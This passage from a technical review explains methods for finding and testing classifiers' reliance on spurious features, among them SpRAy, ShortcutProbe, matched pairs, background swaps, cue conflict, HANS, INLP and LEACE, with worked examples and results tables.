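| Squares, asymmetric | Background brightness | 10 | 9 | 100% |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | Watermark opacity | 10 and 10 | 30 and 12 | 20% and 58% |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | Watermark opacity | 10 | No usable result | – |
| CelebA Blond, both versions | Gender | 10 per group | No usable result | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | Colour cast of the hospital | 10 and 10 | None and 11 | – and 73% |
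| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Colour cast of the hospital | 10 | 11 | 82% |
| Follicles | Size of the follicle | 125 and 114 | 92 and 145 | 76% and 63% |

SpRAy worked well only on Squares, a synthetic dataset where the task is to judge the brightness of a small square. Its worst result was on CelebA Smiling, where it flagged 30 images, 6 of them correctly. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the spurious feature could have done the same. The clarity of the heatmaps didn't predict the quality of the clusters, since clear maps on CelebA often led to poor clusters and less clear maps on Squares led to good ones.

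Some results scored as failures may still be useful. In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped images that had a black bar across part of the slide, and the bar appeared in only one class. In CelebA Blond, it grouped faces by background colour. Both counted as failures because neither was the planned feature, but someone listing candidate shortcuts would want to know about them. Nobody tested whether the models relied on either feature.

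*Counterfactual explanations* use an image generator to change a photograph as little as possible until the classifier changes its answer. A person then looks at what changed, and so doesn't have to guess which property a bright patch on a heatmap stands for. If a smile classifier switches to "smiling" when the face still isn't smiling but the watermark is darker, the watermark is a candidate shortcut. Delzer and Bender used such images for repair and had a model trained on balanced data judge them instead of a person, so they did not measure how well people find shortcuts this way.

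### Searching the representation for misleading features

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, look for shortcuts inside the model without naming them first. Their idea is that if images from different classes all get the answer "waterbird", they may share something that the classifier wrongly treats as evidence for waterbirds. Let v be an image's representation just before the readout. The method learns a matrix A with K columns and projects v onto the space that they span:

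s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv.

It chooses A so that the readout, given only s, still predicts "waterbird", both for real waterbirds and for other birds that the model misclassified as waterbirds. A second term in the loss keeps s close to v, to prevent the method from producing a direction unrelated to the images. The method then retrains the readout to classify the original representations correctly and the projected ones badly.

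The examples come from held-out data, because a probe set made from the Waterbirds training images helped little. Zheng and colleagues split each class into high-loss and low-loss halves and keep the examples with the most confident predictions in each half. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of their method with that of ordinary training and that of plain retraining of the readout on the same half of the validation set, also without group labels.

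| Dataset | Ordinary training | Plain retraining | ShortcutProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3% | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 72.2% | 83.4% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 22.0% | 72.7% | 75.0% |

Most of the gain on Waterbirds and CheXpert seems to come from retraining on held-out data, and only CelebA shows a large extra benefit. A randomly initialised detector also improved results on CheXpert, so it is hard to treat accuracy as proof that the learned space contains the shortcut. The best K on CheXpert was 6, the number of spurious attributes in the dataset. The match is suggestive, but the attributes are combinations of three race categories and two genders, so there is no obvious reason why representing them would take six separate directions. The method also doesn't name the directions it returns, so a person still has to work out what they represent.

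Singh starts from a named candidate and tries to predict whether it will do harm. He trains one linear probe to read the task label from the model's activations and another to read the shortcut, and measures their *entanglement* as

|cos(w_c, w_s)|,

where w_c and w_s are the weight vectors of the two probes. A value of 0 means that the directions are perpendicular. This resembles the condition for a linear readout to ignore a feature, ⟨w, v⟩ = 0, except that a new probe stands in for the model's own readout, and the two need not agree.

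With the capitalisation shortcut in 99% of examples, Llama's accuracy on clean sentences was 49.0%, compared with 93.2% without the shortcut. Entanglement in the deep layers was high, about 0.26 to 0.28. Singh contrasts this with a prefix shortcut, "Speaker 1" for positive sentences and "Speaker 2" for negative ones. Probes could read the prefix almost perfectly, but the final entanglement was only 0.007 in the runs used to compare repairs. He concludes that a shortcut probes can read does little damage if its direction stays separate from the task's.

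Singh's own results make that doubtful. In the main series of runs, the gap for Llama between test sentences with the prefix and without it was 30 points. The gap was 15 points for word overlap in MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and he does regard that shortcut as entangled. Low entanglement is therefore a poor reason to drop a candidate. A penalty on entanglement raised clean accuracy for capitalisation and word overlap but not for the prefix, which fits his account better. However, the gain was exactly 10.0 points in all four successful comparisons, which is odd enough to justify a replication.

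### Internal units that a language model can judge

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents a model's activations with a few active units out of many. People can often name a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it, so SAEs can provide named candidate shortcuts. In a procedure called SHIFT, a person reviews the units that affect a classifier and switches off those that seem irrelevant to the task, such as gender units in a profession classifier.

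Inspecting units is slow, so *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) uses a language model to filter the 50 units most strongly linked to the spurious feature, removing those it can't interpret. Most units passed, and scores before and after filtering had a correlation of 0.81. *SAEBench* (2025), a test suite for sparse autoencoders, drops the filter and selects units by their contribution to a probe, after human and language-model checks found that units chosen this way matched the intended concepts. But both papers start from a labelled spurious feature. Without a label, the language model has to decide what is irrelevant to the task, and a good correlation on known features doesn't show that it can.

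A unit with a sensible name may also have very little effect on the model's output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selected eight units from an aircraft classifier and switched each one off. Switching a unit off at its most active location lowered the score for the correct class by 0.007 on average, and switching it off everywhere lowered the score by 0.098. Changing the matching image regions had much larger effects. The units were active in regions that mattered to the classification, but the evidence was spread over many units.

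Screening units with a probe can also miss some that influence the model and get the direction of others' effects wrong. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the effect that a probe implied for each unit with the effect of removing that unit from a language model. The probe often implied no effect when removal had one, almost always because the unit was never active at the final token. In a further 11 to 24% of cases, the two effects had opposite signs.

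### Why a candidate still needs an intervention

These procedures differ most under perfect confounding, when every bird appears on the background that matches its class. The bird and the background then have the same mutual information with the label, and error clustering has no background-related errors to group. SpRAy may find only one kind of map per class, and so no clusters to separate, although a person looking at the maps could still notice that they highlight the water. ShortcutProbe is of little use unless the held-out data contain some birds on mismatched backgrounds. A named SAE unit for water would still reveal the shortcut if the SAE has such a unit and the judge recognizes that it is irrelevant.

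Even with plenty of exceptions, all of these searches can pick out a feature that accompanies the one the model uses. Errors on birds over land might come from the land, or from those birds being smaller or in shadow. Separating these explanations requires changing the background while leaving the bird unchanged. Doubtful candidates are worth keeping on the list, because a wrong one adds one such test, while a shortcut missing from the list never gets tested.

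## Testing reliance by changing the input

To test whether a model relies on a suspected shortcut, one changes that feature, holds the rest of the input fixed and measures how the output changes. Accuracy on ordinary test data can't replace this experiment, because different rules can give the same answers on that data. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could classify new images of the same kind by shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. When location no longer predicted the label in the test images, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location.

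### Matched pairs

A *matched pair* is two inputs that differ only in the suspected feature, such as the same bird on a land background and on a water background. Two numbers summarise the result. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs in which the predicted label changes. The *mean change in score* over n pairs is

(1/n) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ′) − p(xᵢ)],

where xᵢ is bird i on land, xᵢ′ is the same bird on water, and p is the probability that the model gives to "waterbird".

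The counts in this table are invented.

| Model's answers | 100 waterbirds | 100 landbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both backgrounds | 70 | 82 |
| Right only on the matching background | 24 | 14 |
| Right only on the mismatched background | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong on both | 5 | 3 |

The answer flips in 40 of the 200 pairs, a flip rate of 20%. It follows the background in 38 of those pairs and goes the other way in 2. Accuracy on waterbirds is 94% over water and 71% over land. This 23-point gap is 24 points from flips that follow the background minus 1 point from flips that go the other way. Comparing group accuracies therefore gives only the net effect and would miss flips that cancel out.

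The flip rate misses changes that don't cross the decision threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it counts a bird whose probability goes from 0.49 to 0.51 but not one whose probability rises from 0.60 to 0.99. The mean change in probability weights each case by the size of its change, but increases and decreases cancel out, so both measures are worth reporting.

A high flip rate can have causes other than reliance on the background. Cutting out a bird leaves edges that may affect the model's answer, and a white gull is easier to see against a dark forest than against surf. The direction of the flips helps distinguish reliance from poor visibility, because poor visibility alone gives no reason to expect the answers to follow the background.

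### Swapped backgrounds

The standard background experiment comes from *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020), and the networks it tested are now old. The researchers grouped photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. They then pasted each object onto the background of another image, taken from either the same class or a random one.

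A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had an accuracy of 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% when the backgrounds were replaced with others from the same class, and 76.3% when they were replaced with random ones. Only 6.0 points of the 19.9-point drop can be attributed to the class of the background, because the other 13.9 were lost even when the new background came from the right class. Across networks, the gap between same-class and random backgrounds was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes alone. This gap may still understate reliance, because a background taken from one vehicle can be wrong for another, even though both are in the same class.

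Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. This worst-case figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary background causes this error.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, replaced the choice between right and wrong backgrounds with a graded scale. A classifier's last layer holds one weight vector per class, and they defined the distance between classes i and j as

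Dᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(uᵢ, uⱼ),

where uᵢ and uⱼ are the two vectors. They standardised and averaged these distances over ten classifiers, then pasted objects onto backgrounds from nearer and farther classes. In all 35 models tested, accuracy fell as distance grew, by about 9 to 19 points from the most similar to the most dissimilar backgrounds. The models included CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions.

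Six representative models averaged 13.3% accuracy on backgrounds with no object in them, on a task with 1,000 classes. Most backgrounds lowered accuracy more the less they matched the object, but for a smaller set, often scenes with human surroundings, accuracy rose as the mismatch grew. The steady decline appeared when mismatch was measured with distances taken from image classifiers, including classifiers fitted to independently pretrained networks, but not with distances based on word meanings.

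### Cue conflict

In a cue-conflict test, one input contains two features that point to different labels, and the model's answer shows which feature had more influence. In the best-known example, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used style transfer, which repaints one image in the texture of another, to make pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The 1,280 pictures combined objects and textures that all four of the paper's convolutional networks (CNNs) had classified correctly when shown separately.

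Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape in 95.9% and ResNet-50 in 22.1%. These percentages exclude the many answers that matched neither, which were common because a substantial share of the pictures was hard for both people and networks. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same architecture on images repainted in the styles of random paintings, its share of shape answers rose to 81%. ResNet-50's preference for texture therefore came at least partly from the training data.

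Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three problems with the design:

- The "texture" also carried colour and pieces of local shape, such as contours.
- It covered the whole picture, background included, while the shape occupied only part of it. A network that adds up evidence across the image would therefore receive more evidence for the texture.
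- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Another objection is that a cue conflict measures which cue is more salient. A model may follow texture when the cues disagree and still do well without it. The 2018 result shows that those networks usually followed texture in the conflict images, but it is weaker evidence about which cues they need to classify ordinary photographs.

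### Removing or suppressing a feature

Burgert and colleagues instead propose weakening one feature at a time and measuring how much accuracy remains. They shuffled image patches to disrupt shape, using a 3 × 3 grid for global shape and a 6 × 6 grid for local shape. They smoothed fine detail to reduce texture, and converted images to greyscale to remove colour. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

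| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

On this evidence, the older ResNet-50 depended far more on local shape than on texture, and better training reduced that dependence without a change of architecture. But the columns are hard to compare because the edits differ in strength. In a separate check on 800 images, smoothing left about 52% of the measured texture, while the finer shuffling left only 18% of the measured shape. Some of the difference between 80% and 28% may therefore reflect shuffling being the stronger edit. Comparing models within a column is safer, although shuffling resembles some of the distortions used in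 modern training, which could favour models trained that way. The revision undermines the claim that CNNs are inherently biased towards texture, but it doesn't reliably rank the features.

Removal in text takes more care, because deleting words can change the right answer. (Inserting a single token is easier.) Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had one language model rewrite each text so that a suspected pattern disappeared and the correct label stayed the same, and had a second model check the result. They then measured the mean change in the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern. To count as reliance, the probability had to fall by more than 3 points and the fall had to pass a paired t-test, which divides the mean change by its standard error:

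t = d̄ / (s / √n),

where d̄ is the mean change, s the standard deviation of the changes and n the number of pairs.

BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, were trained on MNLI to decide whether a premise implies a hypothesis. Removing word overlap between the two sentences lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points. Of the ten patterns tested, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, although both had the same training data.

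The tenth pattern combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It had the strongest association with its label, contradiction, of any pattern, but neither model met the test's criterion for relying on it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as proof that a strong correlation need not lead to reliance. But they list a mean change of −7.4 points for this pattern, close to the −7.9 for negation words, which did meet the criterion. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few pairs to detect an effect.

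In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label. If the correct label changed in the other six, a perfect model would change its answers on them, so a mean change of up to 6 points could occur without any shortcut. The overlap effect is well above 6 points, but the negation effect is only slightly above it. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their rewrites often remove several patterns together, so each figure is an upper bound on what one pattern contributes.

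A large effect doesn't make a feature spurious either. In a test of the method on a classifier of toxic comments, removing insults such as "idiot" caused the largest change, about −67 points, but these insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic.

### Test sets with controlled predictivity

One can also test reliance without editing inputs, by selecting or building test examples in which the spurious feature predicts the label better or worse than it did in training. *Focus on This, Not That!* (Lamb, Davies and colleagues, 2025) uses four test sets to evaluate a method for instructing models on which features to use. The feature is as predictive as in training in the first set, more predictive in the second and less predictive in the third. In the fourth, the *flipped* set, each value of the feature goes with a different label than in training.

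Suppose a model follows the spurious feature on a fraction r of examples, chosen independently of everything else, and otherwise uses the core feature with accuracy a. Its accuracy is then

(1 − r)a + rρ,

where ρ is the share of test examples in which the feature still points to the right label. The next table applies this to an invented task with two labels, a training predictivity of 90% and a = 95%.

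| Test set | ρ | Ignores the feature (r = 0) | Sometimes follows it (r = 0.3) | Always follows it (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 90% | 95.0% | 93.5% | 90% |
| Higher | 100% | 95.0% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Lower | 50% | 95.0% | 81.5% | 50% |
| Flipped | 10% | 95.0% | 69.5% | 10% |

The three models score similarly on the "same" set, and the model with the worst shortcut scores best on the "higher" set. The slope of accuracy against ρ is r. Here accuracy falls by 24 points as ρ falls by 80, so the slope is 24/80, which matches the 30%.

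Lamb and colleagues built their sets from MNLI, using the genre of the text as the spurious feature. In training and in the "same" set, they set predictivity to 1/3, which is chance for three labels, so genre carried no information about the label. In the other sets, they set it to 0.9, 0.1 and, with the labels switched, 0.9 again. They also made versions with genres that the model had not seen in training.

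The slope can fall even if the model doesn't rely on genre, because these sets contain different examples rather than edited copies of the same ones. If contradictions in fiction are hard, a set with more of them will have lower accuracy whichever features the model uses. Reporting accuracy for each combination of label and genre shows which combinations cause the drop, but only matched pairs can rule out a difference in difficulty.

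The HANS test set applies the same idea to word overlap. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the MNLI training examples in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The right answer was entailment in 2,158 of them and non-entailment in 261, so complete overlap predicted entailment correctly 89% of the time. HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates, all with complete overlap, but only half are entailments. In one of the others, the premise is "The judge called the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer called the judge". Some of the pairs test whether a model follows two narrower rules, that a premise implies any unbroken run of its words and that it implies any complete clause inside it.

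McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT. All four did well on MNLI's own test set and were almost always right on the entailment half of HANS. On the non-entailment half, they mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 39% on non-entailment pairs whose premise joins two subjects with "and", but 0% on pairs whose hypothesis swaps the premise's subject and object.

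These models may have failed because they couldn't represent the grammar, though McCoy and colleagues doubt this for BERT, which does well on other tasks that require telling subjects from objects. They also used only verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in each relevant construction. A bias towards "entailment" on short, templated sentences is harder to rule out, because HANS has no pairs without overlap for comparison. The rewriting experiment partly provides that comparison, since removing overlap from ordinary MNLI examples lowers the probability of entailment.

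Later models do better on HANS, but not uniformly. In Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 experiments, BERT scored 52.4% overall and RoBERTa scored 74.5%. Always answering "entailment" would score 50%. Size alone may not explain such gains, since *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites an earlier finding that RoBERTa and the much larger GPT-3 performed similarly on HANS after training on MNLI.

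Training data can also bring the shortcut back. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) further trained the language model Llama-2-7B on machine-written examples in which every entailment, and no other pair, had complete overlap. The model's accuracy on overlapping pairs that are not entailments dropped towards zero. Machine-written examples not selected this way did not consistently have this effect.

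### When the edited input is unlike the training data

The main objection to these experiments is that an edited input may be unlike anything the model saw in training, so the output may change largely because the input is strange rather than because of the suspected feature. Geirhos and colleagues raised this problem about their own tests with silhouettes and line drawings, on which networks did badly, and turned to cue conflict partly for that reason. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, warn that masking part of an image can damage its meaning as well as make it unnatural. They fill the masked area with blurred or averaged content from the image, but this only makes the edit less conspicuous.

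A *control edit* addresses the objection more directly. It disturbs the input in the same way but leaves the feature's value unchanged, so its effect can be subtracted from that of the original edit. The same-class backgrounds of Xiao and colleagues serve as such a control, and they accounted for more than two thirds of the drop in the ResNet-50 example. Bersch and colleagues compare pasted images only with other pasted images. The decline with distance remained in all 35 models after they adjusted for the object's size and position. It also remained when they adjusted for visible edges in a separate sample of 30,000 images.

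Ravuru and Srivastava used a language model to rewrite film reviews without particular sentiment words while preserving the sentiment, and BERT's probabilities changed by less than 1 point on average. This is a rough control for tests that rewrite text, because it shows that rewriting by a language model doesn't in itself change the classifier's output much, at least on that task and in the single training run they tried.

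Natural pairs, such as photographs of the same moles with and without surgical ink, avoid artificial edits. Such pairs are rare, and the two photographs in a pair can still differ in lighting or angle.

One can also retrain a model on the edited inputs, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on such images was 17.3 points higher than that of a network trained on the originals. The pasted images therefore still contained enough information about the object to avoid the original network's errors, though part of the gain may come from getting used to pasted edges. A more basic limitation is that retraining produces a different model. If accuracy recovers after a feature is removed, other features were sufficient to learn the task, but the first model may still have relied on the removed one.

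### Tests on recent language and vision-language models

CLIP is the vision-language model most thoroughly tested in this way. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed shape, texture and colour, it came closer to people than the other models did. But its accuracy fell when backgrounds were mismatched, as other models' did. Training on captions may have made CLIP less sensitive to the loss of any one visual cue while leaving it reliant on context.

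In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested language models' reliance on sentence structure. A model asked "Where is Paris undefined?" may still answer "France" because the sentence has the same sequence of parts of speech as a familiar question about places. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2, a family of open models, on facts written in templates, with a different sentence template for each kind of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's genre. They then tested the same facts in their own template and in the template for another kind of fact. The table shows the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter version.

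| Wording of the template | Own template | Another kind's template |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms, which break the meaning | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

The first row is close to a matched pair because the fact is the same and every template neutrally stated that two things are related. The 54-point drop is strong evidence that the model had associated each kind of fact with its template. It is less clear that grammar is the cue, because accuracy was only 13% with random words that kept the parts of speech. The model seems to rely on some of the familiar wording as well.

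The evidence is weaker for models without this special fine-tuning. On tweets labelled by sentiment, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2's score fell from 85% to 48% when Shaib and colleagues replaced a synonym version of the task's usual template with one from another task. They report a similar pattern for GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI. Llama 4 Maverick, a large open-weight model from Meta, showed no consistent pattern on the tweets. Its score stayed at 33% with synonyms, fell from 67% to 22% with antonyms and rose from 50% to 67% with paraphrases. On a language-inference task its score barely changed, going from 84% to 81% with synonyms.

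Newer models have replaced all three, and these scores can't be applied to the newer ones, given how much RoBERTa differed from BERT after the same training. The tests are still easy to run on newer models, including closed ones, because they use only a model's inputs and outputs.

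## Testing reliance by changing internal representations

Some features are hard to change in the input without changing something else. For example, one can't easily remove only the grammar from a sentence, or remove traces of the hospital from an X-ray without altering the anatomy. With access to a model's activations, one can leave the input unchanged and change the model's internal representation of the feature. As with matched pairs, the test is whether the output changes.

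### Why a successful probe is not enough

In the earlier toy example, a linear probe could recover the background perfectly even when the readout ignored it, so a successful probe shows that a model encodes a feature but not that the model relies on it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives two further reasons to be cautious about probes. A probe may detect something correlated with the feature, such as a word's frequency instead of its part of speech. A flexible enough probe can also reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, even when the representation contains no information about the feature.

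*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between a concept and its parent category were often linearly readable in Qwen3 14B, a fairly recent model, but the corresponding directions had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted. In two smaller Llama models, the same method found directions that were both readable and influential.

### Four operations along a direction

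As before, z is the representation, s(z) the readout's score and v the direction along which z moves when the feature changes, now with length 1. The feature's coordinate is a = ⟨z, v⟩. Fel and colleagues compare several measures of how much the score depends on this coordinate, including these four:

- *Delete* the coordinate, which turns z into z − av.
- *Swap* it for another example's coordinate ã, which gives z + (ã − a)v.
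- *Add noise* along v, which gives z + ξv for a random number ξ with mean zero.
- *Take the gradient* along v, ⟨∇s(z), v⟩, which is the rate at which the score changes as z moves along v.

For a linear readout s(z) = ⟨w, z⟩ + b, moving z by a distance t along v changes the score by t⟨w, v⟩. Deletion changes the score by −a⟨w, v⟩, a swap changes it by (ã − a)⟨w, v⟩, and noise changes it by ξ⟨w, v⟩. The gradient along v is ⟨w, v⟩. All four quantities are zero for every example if ⟨w, v⟩ = 0.

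To prove the converse, Fel and colleagues square each measure, so that increases and decreases can't cancel, and average over examples. Each average equals ⟨w, v⟩² times a constant. The constant is 1 for the gradient, the mean of a² for deletion, the variance of ξ for noise and twice the variance of a for swaps. These constants are positive as long as the noise is not zero and the coordinate varies between examples, so each average is zero only if ⟨w, v⟩ = 0.

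For a numerical case, take v = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (3, 1), so that a = 2.6.

| Operation | Resulting z | Score 2z₁ + z₂ | Score 4z₁ − 3z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 7 | 9 |
| Delete | (1.44, −1.08) | 1.8 | 9 |
| Swap in a coordinate of −1 | (0.84, −1.88) | −0.2 | 9 |
| Add noise of 0.5 | (3.3, 1.4) | 8 | 9 |
| Gradient along v | – | 2 | 0 |

The readout in the last column has the larger weights, but they cancel along v, so it ignores the feature completely.

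Deletion, gradients, noise and swaps can disagree when the readout is nonlinear. Suppose the score is max(0, a − 1) and an example has coordinate a = 0. Deletion, the gradient and a little noise all give an effect of zero, but swapping in a coordinate of 3 raises the score by 2. Swaps also have the advantage of using only coordinates that occur in the data, whereas deletion sets the coordinate to zero, which may be an unusual value unless the activations are centred. A swap can still produce an unfamiliar combination, as pasting a bird onto a new background can.

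### Difference of means or probe

These tests are only as good as the direction v. Two common estimates are the difference of means (DoM) and the weight vector of a linear probe. To see how they can differ, suppose that the activations have two entries, that the feature shifts their mean by Δ = (1, 0), and that within each group their covariance is

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

The DoM is (1, 0). The least-squares linear detector points along Σ⁻¹Δ. Since Σ⁻¹ = [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]] / 0.36, this is the direction (1, −0.8). Its cosine with the DoM is 1/√1.64 ≈ 0.78, so the two directions are about 39 degrees apart.

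On its own, the second entry carries no information about the feature, but it shares much of its noise with the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second entry from the first reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.6 and leaves the gap between the groups at 1. If the noise is normally distributed and the two groups are equally common, accuracy rises from 69% to 80%.

The probe is therefore better for detection, but the DoM is better for intervention because the activations move along (1, 0) when the feature changes. This movement changes the score of a readout with weights (0.8, 1) by 0.8, but every test along the probe's direction, (1, −0.8), would show no change because that direction is perpendicular to the readout's weights. The score of a readout with weights (0, 1) doesn't depend on the feature, but the same tests would change it and wrongly suggest that it does.

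The DoM works only if nothing else differs between the two sets of examples. In the toy representation with one entry for the bird and one for the background, each +1 or −1, the average Waterbirds training image on water differs from the average one on land by 2 in the background entry. It also differs by 1.67 in the bird entry, because most birds on water are waterbirds. The DoM therefore has a cosine of only 0.77 with the true background direction, so a model that used only the bird would seem to rely on the background. Fel and colleagues avoid this by estimating the direction from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds.

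Probes trained on confounded data also learn spurious features. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that concept directions taken from probes often classify accurately but depend heavily on features that are only correlated with the concept.

### Amnesic probing

If a feature occupies several directions, changing one of them may not be enough. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed all the linear information they could find about a feature, then measured how much worse the model did its task. They used *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), a method from *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020).

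INLP starts by training a linear probe, with weight matrix W, to predict the feature. The nullspace of W is the set of vectors x for which Wx = 0. If P is the projection onto this nullspace, then WPx = 0 for every x, so the probe's output is the same for all projected activations. For a binary feature and a probe direction u of length 1, P = I − uuᵀ. A new probe may still be able to predict the feature from the projected activations, so INLP repeats the training and projection until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common class.

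The two-entry example shows the drawback of this. Projecting out (1, −0.8) leaves 62% of the distance between the group means, so a second probe still beats chance. Removing that probe's direction as well erases both entries, even though the second had no information about the feature on its own. Projecting out the DoM instead takes one step and leaves the second entry intact.

Elazar and colleagues tested BERT's final representation by removing directions from it. Before the removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. This score was high because the words were visible in the input. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions.

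| Information removed | Accuracy of a probe (most common class) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
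| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing grammatical relations ruined word prediction, but removing phrase boundaries did no harm, even though probes read the boundaries more accurately. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the effect of removal, but six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The phrase boundaries are therefore more convincing evidence that a model can encode a property without using it. This evidence covers only the final layer, and BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing the boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, so BERT may make some use of them in that setting.

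The large drops are harder to interpret because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representation leaves little information for any task. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the model the correct labels for the removed property and retraining the layers after the removal. This restored word accuracy to at least 92% for every property except grammatical relations. Accuracy there reached 73.8%, so INLP had removed other useful information along with the relations.

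Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a max-margin probe can use task features even when the concept's own features separate the data perfectly. This happens if the task features also separate the examples closest to the boundary.

Suppose z₁ is the task feature, z₂ is the concept, and the readout is s = z₁. If the concept probe points along (0.6, 0.8), projecting out its direction changes the score to 0.64z₁ − 0.48z₂. An example at (1, 2) goes from a score of 1 to −0.32 and changes class. Under amnesic probing, the resulting loss of accuracy would count as evidence of reliance on the concept, although the original readout did not use it. Removing random directions as a control does not rule out this error, because the loss comes from the particular direction the probe learned.

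### LEACE and what it guarantees

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) does not need a trained probe. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict the feature with lower expected loss than a constant answer if and only if the mean activation is the same for every value of the feature. This holds for any convex loss, such as cross-entropy.

If c is the feature's value and μ_c the mean activation for that value, Jensen's inequality gives

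E[ℓ(Wx + b, c)] ≥ E[ℓ(Wμ_c + b, c)].

When all the means equal μ, the right-hand side is the loss of the constant answer Wμ + b, so no linear classifier can have a lower loss than the best constant answer. Conversely, if a constant answer minimises cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to W must be zero at W = 0, so the means must be equal.

Equal means are equivalent to zero covariance between the activations and the feature's labels. A linear edit Px + b multiplies that covariance by P, so P has to map it to zero. Many matrices do this, and LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For a feature with two values, the edit is

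r(x) = x − [Δᵀ Σ⁻¹(x − μ) / (Δᵀ Σ⁻¹Δ)] Δ,

where Σ is now the covariance of all the activations. LEACE thus uses the probe's direction, Σ⁻¹Δ, to estimate how much of the feature is present, and then subtracts that amount along the DoM. In the two-entry example, with equal groups and an overall mean of zero, it replaces (x₁, x₂) with (0.8x₂, x₂). The mean squared change is 0.61, compared with 1.25 for setting x₁ to zero.

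The guarantee is narrower than it may sound:

- It covers convex losses but not accuracy. Suppose an activation is always 0 on land, while on water it is 1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both means are 0, yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 87.5% of a balanced set correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUC, which is 0.75 in this example.
- Equal means over the whole dataset need not be equal within each class. As Ravfogel and colleagues point out, a linear probe may still recover gender among nurses after a method has hidden it across all professions.
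- Nonlinear classifiers may still read the feature. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. LEACE leaves the same gap.

LEACE also can't correct confounded data. If waterbirds mostly appear on water in the examples used to fit it, equalising the mean representations of the two backgrounds removes information about the birds too.

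### Repeating the BERT experiment

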